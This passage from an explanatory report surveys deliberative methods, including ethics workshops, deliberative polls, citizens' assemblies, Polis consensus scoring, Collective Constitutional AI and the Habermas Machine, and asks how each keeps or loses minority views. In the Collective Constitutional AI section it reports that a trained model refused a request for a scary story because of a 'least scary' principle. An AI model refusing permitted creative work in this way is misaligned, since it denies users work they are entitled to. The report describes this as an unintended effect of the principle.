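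The evidence for these effects comes from follow-up messages and check-ins, which the facilitators did not collect systematically. Teams that wrote objectives into their plans may have been more committed from the start. All seven researchers worked for Google during at least part of the project, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out self-serving judgements. Participation was voluntary, and teams close to a major launch tended to postpone taking part, so the programme is weak evidence of how a team would behave just before a release.

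Lange and colleagues also warn that turning an ethical commitment into a manageable task can weaken the commitment. If the physician objects that patients have not agreed to the risk, "rewrite the consent notice" fits into a planning document more easily than "do not release the model".

### Card games

Role-play lets people voice a criticism without presenting it as their own. In *Judgment Call The Game*, which is based on Microsoft's ethical principles, a team picks a real or invented product and identifies the people it affects, including those it excludes. Players draw cards for a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a rating, then write a review of the product as that stakeholder.

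A player who draws a low rating has to write a negative review, whatever they think of the product. Colleagues can't tell which complaints are sincere, so the card works a little like the die in a randomised response survey. For the same reason, an organiser can't count the reviews as votes. The game's designers found that it allowed uncomfortable conversations, but *Power and Play* cautions that nobody knows how those conversations might prevent harm in real products.

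*Power and Play* used a similar game, What Could Go Wrong?, with 16 people in three company teams and a group of activists. Players combined a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a card such as "blind user" or "random crashes" and discussed the possible harms. The "random crashes" card led one man to tell his teammates for the first time that a robot he had once worked on had killed its operator, although the team often discussed safety.

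Unlike most workshop studies, this one included private interviews afterwards with 15 of the 16 players. During the game, one woman had criticised the monitoring software on company laptops, but she said she would not have done so in front of managers. Another was holding back most of her disagreements at work after a confidant told her that she complained too much. Members of the one team that played with its manager said they felt free to speak. Several participants described colleagues narrowing a discussion to whatever was "in scope", which lets a team set a concern aside without saying whether it is justified.

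Players spoke freely partly because the game had no consequences for their own projects. One participant had noticed in earlier training that people became defensive when the conversation turned to their own work. The researchers concluded that such games are unlikely to change products directly but may help people find allies. For the engineer and the physician, an ally could matter more than any written results of the game. The researchers did not follow the teams to see whether any alliances lasted.

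### What reaches the notes

People who were not at a workshop usually know it only from a summary, and two careful readers can disagree about what the participants said. In *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026), two people separately marked the values, conflicts between values and points of agreement in six invented conversations about public safety. They marked 84 items between them, but only 28 appeared on both lists.

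The two then met to agree on a final list. They kept all 28 items both had marked, 86% of those only the first person had marked, and 23% of those only the second had marked. This was a bachelor's thesis with two coders, and some of the discarded items were probably mistakes. But a company that relies on one note-taker could easily lose a point that another would have recorded. To avoid this, it could have two people take notes separately and keep both versions.

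Even with better notes, researchers could not tell whether the workshop itself had suppressed a view. They would need to ask participants for their private judgements before and after it, and put the same questions to similar people who did not attend.

### The Canadian AI & Society workshops

Even complete workshop notes leave out the views of people who did not attend. Between March 2019 and January 2020, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit research organisation, held ten AI & Society workshops under Canada's federal AI strategy. About 25 people attended each one, and the subjects included health care, elections, children and Indigenous communities. *Workshopping AI* (Rasky, 2022) argues that these supposedly inclusive events were open only to an elite.

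CIFAR's reports, which Rasky quotes, give the organisers' account. CIFAR wanted to bring together academics, officials, companies and nonprofits that usually discussed AI separately. It said its forums included people with different ethnic and religious backgrounds, personal experiences and career stages. It invited proposals from around the world and received 39 from 21 countries.

Rasky replies that the participants were still academics, officials, activists and others with special knowledge or influence, and that workshop leaders recruited them through their professional networks. Nobody took part simply as a user of AI or as a worker whose job it might replace. Rasky thinks such people should take part because they suffer many of AI's harms and see effects that experts miss. The release panel has a similar gap, since the physician is independent of the company but is not a patient who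 would bear the risk.

Rasky worked from CIFAR's published documents and did not observe the workshops. CIFAR did not publish attendance lists, so Rasky's claim that no ordinary members of the public took part rests on general descriptions of who attended. The documents also cannot show what ordinary users would have said, or whether they would have rejected recommendations such as teaching children and parents how algorithms work. Rasky makes the same complaint about CIFAR's AI Futures Policy Labs, but it is less convincing there because CIFAR set up the labs specifically to teach policymakers about AI.

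A more varied guest list might not have made the outcome more open. Rasky cites research by Anne Kerr on British forums about genetics that included patients and carers. They could discuss details such as the wording of consent forms but not the future direction of research, and the recommendations reflected only the experts' views. Comparing what participants asked for with what the organisers put in the report is a better test of inclusiveness than the guest list. Readers could apply this test to other consultations with selected guests, such as Anthropic's dialogues with religious and philosophical groups.

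Rasky recommends deliberative panels of ordinary citizens. If experts are also members, Rasky suggests giving the citizens extra powers, such as the right to make the final changes to the report. The physician could then delete "the panel was broadly comfortable" before the executives read it.

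## Field trials of deliberative panels

Rasky recommends a panel of ordinary citizens, which could include some of the patients who would bear the risk that worries the physician. Universities, governments and a few technology companies have held such panels on AI since 2023. Many participants change their minds. Minority views stay visible in the results when participants give their final judgements on a private questionnaire, but joint recommendations are more likely to hide them. In either format, a few members may do most of the talking, and one large experiment suggests that the group's make-up and voting rule affect which members do.

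### Deliberative polling

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the *deliberative poll* because ordinary surveys often ask people about subjects they have barely considered. Organisers survey a cross-section of the public, bring the participants together, often over a weekend, to learn about the subject and discuss it, and then survey them again.

Organisers of deliberative panels choose participants by lot, so that neither they nor the most eager volunteers decide who attends. They may also stratify the draw, which means grouping people by characteristics such as age and education and drawing a set number from each group.

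Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. This helps to prevent group polarisation, because people receive the arguments for a view even if nobody at their table holds it. On the release panel, the point about patients' consent would be in the briefing, so the other members would receive it even if the physician never got a chance to raise it.

A moderator divides the speaking time in each small group. The group then agrees on questions for experts who disagree with one another. If only the company's safety team answered, participants could mistake its opinion about which failures matter for fact. However, a question that interests only one member, such as a physician, may not make the group's list.

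The groups do not have to reach a verdict. Each participant privately answers the original questions again, and the organisers report how many people gave each answer. A control group completes both surveys without taking part in the event, since the news or the first survey itself can also change people's opinions.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has sponsored several deliberative polls on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023 on how chatbots should treat their users. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. The participants considered 38 proposals in video meetings over a weekend. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and stepped in when someone was uncivil.

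The table shows the share of participants in favour of three proposals before and after the event.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 48% → 48% | 42% → 40% | 38% → 54% | 39% → 43% |
| Informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |

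The control groups help show which changes came from the forum. On a scale from 0 to 10, Brazilian participants' support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points more than the control group's. Across the four countries, the change in participants' ratings of a proposal differed significantly from the control group's in 30 cases. With about 36 proposals in each country, chance alone would produce around seven. The forum therefore changed opinions, but on most proposals any effect was too small to detect. The United States had only four significant differences, and chance would produce about two.

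The comparison is also less controlled than a laboratory experiment. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey, and people willing to give up a weekend may differ from those willing to fill in another form. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the deliberation began.

Support for romantic uses ended at about 37% in every country, although more than 70% of participants wanted developers to train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship. A panel that had to write one recommendation might well have proposed the restriction and left out the 37% who supported romantic uses. In Germany, the share opposed stayed at about 50% while the share answering "do not know" fell from 13% to 5%, which suggests that few opponents changed their minds. However, these totals could hide people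 who switched in opposite directions.

After a weekend of discussion, some participants still gave inconsistent answers. In Brazil, 78% wanted chatbots restricted to friendly companionship and 64% thought users should be free to interact with them in any legal way, so at least 42% must have supported both. A company that had asked only one of these questions would have misunderstood what Brazilians wanted.

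A representative sample also cannot show what every small group thinks. Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with no more than primary education were 30 to 40 percentage points less likely than others to want predictable answers from chatbots intended for information, but this group made up about 1% of the 414 Spanish participants, or four people. To learn what such a group thinks, organisers have to invite more of its members than a proportional sample would include. This is harder when several characteristics matter at once. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes a policy brief that urges the EU to consider how different disadvantages combine.

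### What the companies did with the results

Meta has since moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers an October 2024 forum with nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They were more open to these uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

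Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, said Meta was publishing the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too. Before the results came out, a Meta representative told the website Democracy Technologies that the company was committed to such input but still working out how to use it in its decisions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted and calls public consultation an important step, but names no product or rule that the company changed.

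Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the 2025 results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. That may be true, but almost any results will support something a company already does. A forum would be a better test if the sponsor announced beforehand which result would change its plans.

Sponsors can also limit which objections a panel may raise. Meta chose the four countries in 2023, and the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave once people were using them. Participants could not say that a model was too dangerous to release, so the forum did not measure how much risk the public would tolerate. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on that kind of question, independent of AI companies and national governments.

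### Assemblies that write joint recommendations

In a *citizens' assembly*, members chosen by lot hear from experts, talk in small groups, and then write recommendations together. Smaller versions are often called citizens' juries. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports on a jury of 24 members who made 25 recommendations about AI in Irish health care.

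Panel members who write their own recommendations can propose things that a questionnaire didn't offer. From April to June 2026, 78 residents of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia met on eight days to discuss digital technology in old age. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that they wanted a chatbot to answer questions about long-term care, but only alongside local people such as neighbourhood nurses. A survey asking whether they approved of a care chatbot could have missed that condition.

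Assemblies take more of people's time than deliberative polls, and few of those invited volunteer (7.5% in North Rhine-Westphalia). Organisers of a four-day assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 wrote to 7,000 people. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 of them were willing and able to attend, and 40 took part.

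The Swiss organisers' comparison of these groups shows how volunteering can reduce a minority's share. People who placed themselves at the right-hand end of the political scale made up 11.2% of respondents but only 6.8% of volunteers. A weighted draw, which gave volunteers from underrepresented categories a better chance of selection, raised their share to 8.1%, or three of the 37 members who stated a position.

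The organisers balanced the group by age, sex, education and politics, among other things, but not by views on AI, although the questionnaire had asked about them. Of the respondents, 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative. Selecting members from both groups in proportion would have prevented either group from being nearly absent by chance.

The preamble to the Swiss report nevertheless presents convictions that "the participants" share, such as that AI is a "good servant, bad master". They may have agreed after four days together, but people who disagree about nearly every use of AI could also accept that phrase, because it does not specify which uses would make AI a master. Members of an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, also aimed for joint recommendations instead of majority votes, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines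 for local government*. If assemblies also held a private vote on each recommendation and published the count, readers could see how many members had doubts.

Public bodies have made firmer promises to assemblies than Meta has made to its forums. Before the 29 members of the Snohomish assembly first met in spring 2026, the county council promised to officially receive and respond to their proposals. The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia agreed to debate its assembly's recommendations and pass them to the relevant committees. Neither promised to adopt the proposals, but a public reply makes it harder to ignore them without giving a reason.

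### Who speaks and who has influence

People included in a deliberating group may still go unheard. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested how a group's gender make-up and decision rule affect who speaks. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with between zero and five women in each. A dice roll determined whether each group would decide by majority or unanimously.

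Before earning money by correcting spelling mistakes, group members had to choose the most just way of sharing out their earnings, for example by letting everyone keep what they earned or by guaranteeing a minimum income. This value judgement had real, if small, consequences. Groups talked for 25 minutes on average, with a separate microphone recording each member, and then voted by secret ballot.

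In a group of five, an equal share of the conversation is 20%. The table shows the average share for each woman and each man.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

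Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke 60% as much as the average man in her group. When the group had to be unanimous, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Karpowitz and colleagues think a unanimity rule leads people to expect everyone to contribute, since any member can block a decision. But the rule also led a lone man to speak more. He already spoke about as much as the women in his group under majority rule, and under unanimity he took up 29% of the conversation.

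After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. No lone woman in a majority-rule group received the most votes. Where women were outnumbered, a woman received the most votes in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. Where women outnumbered men, a woman did so in 73% of groups under majority rule and 53% under unanimity. People who talked more received more votes. Differences in talking time accounted for an estimated 59% of the combined effect of group composition and decision rule on the gap in influence, although the experimenters did not assign talking time.

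Women spoke less whether or not most of the group shared their initial preference, so the data do not support the idea that they stayed quiet because somebody else had already made their point. Interruptions may be part of the explanation. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that when women were few in a majority-rule group, they had a negative balance of interruptions and then lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's.

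Each combination of rule and composition had only six to ten groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In majority-rule groups with three women, women still spoke much less than men, which did not fit the predicted pattern. All participants were white and non-Hispanic, and nobody actively moderated the discussions.

The experiment also studied a social group, women, rather than people with a rare opinion. The physician might be one of six women on the panel and still be alone in her judgement. A unanimity rule would probably get her more of a hearing, because the others would need her vote. But it would also give them a reason to wear her down, as Kaplan and Miller's experiment suggests, and Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may press minorities to go along in the end.

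### Polarisation and domination in deliberative polls

Supporters of deliberation reply that a well-run event prevents these problems. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, write that participants' opinions tend to become more moderate in deliberative forums, and attribute this to reflection rather than pressure to conform.

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn, 2022) is the broadest test of the claim. It examined how each small group's opinions changed on each issue in 21 deliberative polls, which gave 2,601 combinations of group and issue. It tested whether members' opinions became more alike, whether a group's average moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether the average moved towards the views of socially advantaged members. None of these happened routinely or strongly. Opinions became very slightly more alike, but groups were a little more likely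 to moderate than to polarise, and a little more likely to move away from the advantaged members' views than towards them.

The first of the three tests is the most relevant to a lone dissenter. If nine members rate a release 7 out of 10 and the tenth rates it 0 but then gives in, the group's opinions become much more alike. Luskin and colleagues should have noticed if this had happened in most groups. But an average over thousands of cases can show little convergence even if dissenters give in in some groups, provided that opinions spread out in others.

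Fishkin also invented the method he helped evaluate. The 2022 study measured where opinions ended up, whereas Karpowitz and colleagues measured who talked and who seemed influential. A group would pass the 2022 test even if one man wasted half the session talking and persuaded nobody. Both studies can be right, and neither shows whether anyone answered a rare argument.

In Meta's 2023 forum, men in Spain were at first 19 points more favourable than women to unrestricted use of chatbots, including for romance. The gap narrowed to 12 points because women moved towards the men's position. In Brazil, the gap over humanlike chatbots widened from 7 points to 14, so women giving way to men cannot explain the changes in both countries.

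### Seating, moderation and the final vote

A deliberative poll tests several safeguards together, so organisers cannot tell from its results which of them matter. The control group heard no experts, read no briefing and met no moderator, so a difference between it and the participants reflects the combined effect of the safeguards. For most individual design choices, organisers have to rely on other experiments or on experience.

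Some direct evidence suggests that moderation limits polarization. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) put Finns who agreed about the status of the Swedish language into discussion groups. Some groups had a facilitator and rules for respectful discussion, while others talked freely. The groups that talked freely became much more extreme in their views than the facilitated groups did. A facilitator may be less effective at evening out influence. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that moderators often try harder to get every view mentioned than to give everyone equal time.

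The number of like-minded people at a table probably matters too, since Asch's students resisted a majority much better with one ally. If organisers seat 100 participants at random at ten tables of ten, and ten participants share a minority view, each of those ten has about a 41% chance of having no ally at the table. If the company split its twelve advisers at random into three tables of four, the engineer and the physician would have only a 27% chance of sitting together.

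Organisers could use the first questionnaire to seat dissenters in pairs. In the example with 100 participants, each dissenter would then have an ally, but five tables would have no dissenters, compared with about three under random seating. Participants at those tables would have to get the minority's argument from the briefing and the plenary session. None of the deliberative polls described here compared paired seating with random seating.

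People who share a minority view could also meet on their own beforehand. The women in the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues talked longest in all-female groups, which suggests a separate meeting could help people work out what they want to say. It could also make them more extreme, although the Finnish results suggest a facilitator would limit this. Neither experiment had people meet separately and then join a mixed group, so whether they would then speak up more is still a guess.

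Laboratory experiments support asking people for their judgement privately before discussion and, less strongly, asking them again privately afterwards. But a secret ballot does not make the conversation fairer. Every group that Karpowitz and colleagues studied voted secretly, including those where the only woman barely spoke.

The release panel might get the benefit of a unanimity rule without the pressure to agree. The moderator would keep the discussion open until all twelve advisers had said that the group understood their view. Each adviser would then vote privately, and the votes would not have to match. Some evidence supports each part, but the combination is untested.

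### Staff and outsiders on one panel

According to *Deliberate research as a tool to make value judgements*, deliberative designs tend to separate facts sharply from values, rely on outside experts and treat participants as essentially alike. The company's release panel does not fit this pattern, because its members differ in knowledge, rank and financial interest. Its experts also vote, whereas experts in a citizens' panel answer questions and leave.

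Mixed panels have precedents. In Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, 33 politicians sat with 66 citizens, and Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020) found only limited signs that the politicians dominated. But the politicians did not employ the citizens, and the citizens outnumbered them two to one, whereas on the release panel staff outnumber outsiders two to one. More recently, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the Data and AI Exchange, an assembly of stakeholders. Its designer, Oliver Escobar, says that stakeholders with enough time and structure can produce useful ideas across sectors, but this does not show whether a junior member could contradict a senior one.

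The company could have the staff who ran the tests answer the outsiders' questions as witnesses, then let the outsiders deliberate without them. The staff would hold their own discussion, and the company would report the two groups' private votes side by side. If one of the four outsiders and one of the eight staff had doubts, executives would see that doubts were twice as common among the outsiders, though with such small groups one changed vote could erase or reverse the difference.

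The engineer would speak less freely with his manager beside him, so the outsiders could question him alone. They could ask him separately what the logs show (his *p*) and how much risk he would accept (his *t*). He might mention the failure that the company's summary left out, and the physician would hear about it before she voted. But his colleagues would not hear her explain why the patients' consent matters unless the two groups met again before the final vote.

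## Trials of software that combines many judgements

Software could pass on the physician's explanation to the staff without another meeting, and could do the same for thousands of people, too many for a moderated meeting. Some programs let people vote on each other's statements, then calculate which statements have support across opposing groups. Others use a language model to write a text that the whole group might endorse. In trials, both approaches have found positions that people with different views could accept. But these programs are mostly used to find agreement, so a minority position can still disappear.

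### Voting without replying

Polis is an open-source web tool that dates from 2012. An organiser asks an open question, such as "What should decide whether we release this model?" Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but cannot reply to them. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021) that leaving out replies makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic. People who dislike a statement can vote against it or write a better one.

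The software records the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement. It then uses principal components analysis, a statistical method for reducing many columns to a few, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. Finally, it divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups. It never analyses the wording of the statements, so it works in any language.

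In 2015, nearly 2,000 people in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how the government should treat Uber. They split into supporters and opponents, but both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. Small changes in wording affected whether a statement divided people. Uber's opponents rejected a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. The wording of the question also matters, as it does in surveys. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) classes the question of what makes a protest appropriate as controversial, but the question of what makes one inappropriate as consensual.

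Moderators of the Uber discussion cut nearly 200 statements to 98, removing those they thought unclear, irrelevant or already covered. A moderator could easily mistake a rare objection for an irrelevant one, or for a badly worded version of a common one. The software also dropped everyone who had voted on fewer than seven statements, which left 1,238 people in the analysis.

### A score for agreement across groups

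Polis ranks statements by a score for *group-informed consensus*. For each opinion group, it estimates the share of members who agree with a statement as

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the groups' shares together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anybody has voted and keep a handful of votes from pushing it to 0% or 100%.

Suppose 100 employees vote on three statements about the medical chatbot, and Polis sorts them into groups of 80 and 20.

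| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Release it to everyone now | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.21 |
| B. Release it only to hospitals at first | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |
| C. Do not release it until patients can refuse the risk | 4 | 19 | 23% | 0.06 |

A simple count puts A first, but A's consensus score is (77/82) × (5/22), or about 0.21, because most of the smaller group rejects it. B scores (57/82) × (15/22), or about 0.47, and ranks first on this measure. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this approach "bridging-based ranking", which favours whatever wins approval across different groups.

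The score stops the 80 from simply overriding the 20, but it does not give the 20 what they want. C comes last by either method, although 19 of the 20 support it. Executives who received only the list of consensus statements would learn that a hospital release was popular but might never hear about the patients' right to refuse.

Polis has another measure that would pick out C. It divides the estimated share of a group's members who agree with a statement by the estimated share among everyone else. For C and the smaller group, that is 0.91 divided by 0.06, so members of this group are about 15 times as likely to agree as other employees. The full Polis report lists the statements that distinguish each group in this way. An organiser who wants to preserve minority views should therefore pass on these lists as well as the consensus statements.

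### Minorities too small to form a group

The consensus score protects a minority only if the software puts its members in their own group. Suppose 90 of 100 employees agree with a statement and ten disagree. If the software puts those ten in one group and the other 90 in another, the statement scores (91/92) × (1/12), or 0.08. If it splits the employees into two groups of 50, with five objectors in each, the statement scores (46/52)², or 0.78.

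People who object to one thing but otherwise vote like their colleagues will probably be scattered in this way. In the Uber discussion, the map's two dimensions captured only about 28% of the variation in votes, so people placed close together on the map could still disagree about a lot.

The order in which Polis shows statements can also work against rare views. Its formula gives a large boost to new statements and to those that help place people on the map, but it also favours statements that have already won agreement. If two statements are otherwise alike, one with 70% support so far is about 12 times as likely to come up next as one with 20%. Participants also had no way to mark a statement as especially important to them, so the physician's one vote for patients' consent would count the same as a colleague's vote for a clearer menu. Small and colleagues hoped to add a way to do this.

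Polis needs at least dozens of participants to work well, so it would suit the company's workforce better than its panel of twelve. An organiser can also ask for rare views directly. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, did this for *Your Outlier Opinions on AI*. People at a workshop submitted opinions that they expected few others there to share, then voted on them anonymously. The nonprofit warned that the results could not be fully representative, but participants could discover that others shared an opinion they had thought was rare.

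### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by the same nonprofit and Anthropic to train a language model on the results of a Polis discussion. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible responses. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles.

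The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, income and location. Participants also needed to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read about it in the news, because pilot studies without this filter had drawn more junk responses. The filter also excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, although chatbots may affect them too.

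Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a principle cannot give a chatbot the means to report anything. That is a reasonable technical objection, but whether an AI should inform on its users is also a value judgement.

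Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by consensus score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group. A statement with 80% support in both groups would score 0.64 and fall below the cut-off. "Pass" votes lowered the score just as disagreement did. Matching the length of the existing constitution made the two lists easier to compare, but it was not a reason to consider 80% agreement too low.

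Some excluded statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", had little support from anyone. Others split the groups. The researchers had written two opposing statements to start the discussion, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither made the list. The method therefore selected principles that nearly everybody liked and left out a dispute over which principle should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

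Three people independently merged similar statements and then resolved their disagreements. The researchers reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final public constitution had 75 principles. It shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's constitution but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

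### What the public principles changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They compared the models on standard tests and had paid raters choose between their responses. They used these choices to calculate Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
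| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The models differed by 22 points on harmlessness, which was barely statistically significant, although they are equivalent according to the paper's abstract. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

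The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the other declined to take a view. But the public constitution also included a principle favouring the "least scary" response, and the public model refused a user's request for a scary story about death. People who voted for that principle may not have considered such requests. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour and giving them a chance to deliberate.

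The study could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. The raters were different people from the participants who wrote the principles, so their choices do not show whether those participants would have liked the result.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis participants can only vote on statements that somebody has written. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, used language models to write new statements. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

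The system usually works with a group of five.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of up to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the best.
3. The members rank the leading drafts themselves, and everyone receives the winner.
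4. Each member privately writes a critique. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
5. Each member chooses between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. The physician could explain her objection without waiting for a turn or watching her colleagues' faces. But she would see their views only through the group statements, so she could not ask the engineer what he had found in the logs.

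The rule for the simulated election affects how much a dissenter counts. Suppose the system predicts that four members would rate draft X at 5 out of 5 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate draft Y at 4. A ranked vote would choose X by four to one, but a rule that picks the draft with the highest minimum rating would choose Y. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on the system, reports that researchers tried the second kind of rule in an earlier version, and that organisers could adjust the voting rule to give minorities more weight.

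A fair voting rule does not help if the predictions are worse for some people than for others. The essay warns that language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The members' own votes provide some protection, but members can vote only on the drafts the system shows them.

### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other five members then compared the mediator's statement with one from the Habermas Machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

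The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the system would do better than a professional mediator. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but group members still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators had no critique stage, so the comparison tested only how well the machine and the mediators could combine the initial opinions.

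Another 155 people, acting as outside judges, found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. They found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. A group could therefore prefer the machine's text even if it represented the dissenter no better.

Members liked the statements better after the system revised them using the members' critiques. In three sets of groups, they preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked it better only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, and members ranked statements from a version of the system that used them higher than statements from a version that ignored them.

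### Whether dissenters gained weight

Tessler and colleagues measured how closely the statements matched the opinions of majority and minority members, using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers. According to the essay, the first statements reflected each side's views roughly in proportion to its size, while the revised ones gave the minority more weight than that. One likely reason is that most of the useful complaints came from dissenters, since people who liked the first statement had little to criticise.

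This is some of the best evidence that software can keep a minority's reasons in the result, but a statement can include a dissenter's words without moving towards her conclusion. The first statement on the chatbot might read, "We support the release because the tests were thorough." After the physician's critique, it might become, "We support the release, although patients have not agreed to the risk and the company should explain it to them clearly." Half of the revised statement concerns her objection, but it still supports the release she opposes.

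Support for the majority position also rose after deliberation. Groups became less divided when the system mediated, but not when members only read each other's opinions. The minority's reasons may have received more space in the statements while its position lost supporters. Some dissenters may have been persuaded once their objections were taken seriously, and others may have given up.

*Computation and Deliberation*, a *Communications of the ACM* reply to the experiment, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. This is partly a practical point for the release panel, because executives who read the physician's objection in a statement may take her more seriously after questioning her in person.

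### Minority opinions in AI-written summaries

In a group of five, each person can check whether a draft reflects what they wrote, but hardly anyone will read a thousand people's comments, so an organiser may ask a language model to summarise them. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that limits on how much text a model could process at once significantly affected the quality of its results. Later models could process far more text but still had trouble with minority opinions.

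Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well 18 models summarise people's opinions. They collected 3,000 Americans' opinions on ten questions about subjects such as tipping, refugees and health care. Another 4,500 people stated their own opinions and rated summaries written by models. The researchers trained a smaller model to imitate these ratings, then used it to score how well each summary represented each opinion. Scores rose with the number of opinions a model received, up to about 100, then levelled off.

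The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. All 18 models were worse at representing the people who said yes than at representing everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the question about how AI had changed people's lives.

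The researchers then used software to find unusual opinions on all ten questions. The average gap was 0.036, or about 0.3 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random. An average gap of 0.036 could mean that summaries represent every minority opinion slightly worse, or that they represent nine out of ten perfectly well and do almost three points worse on the tenth.

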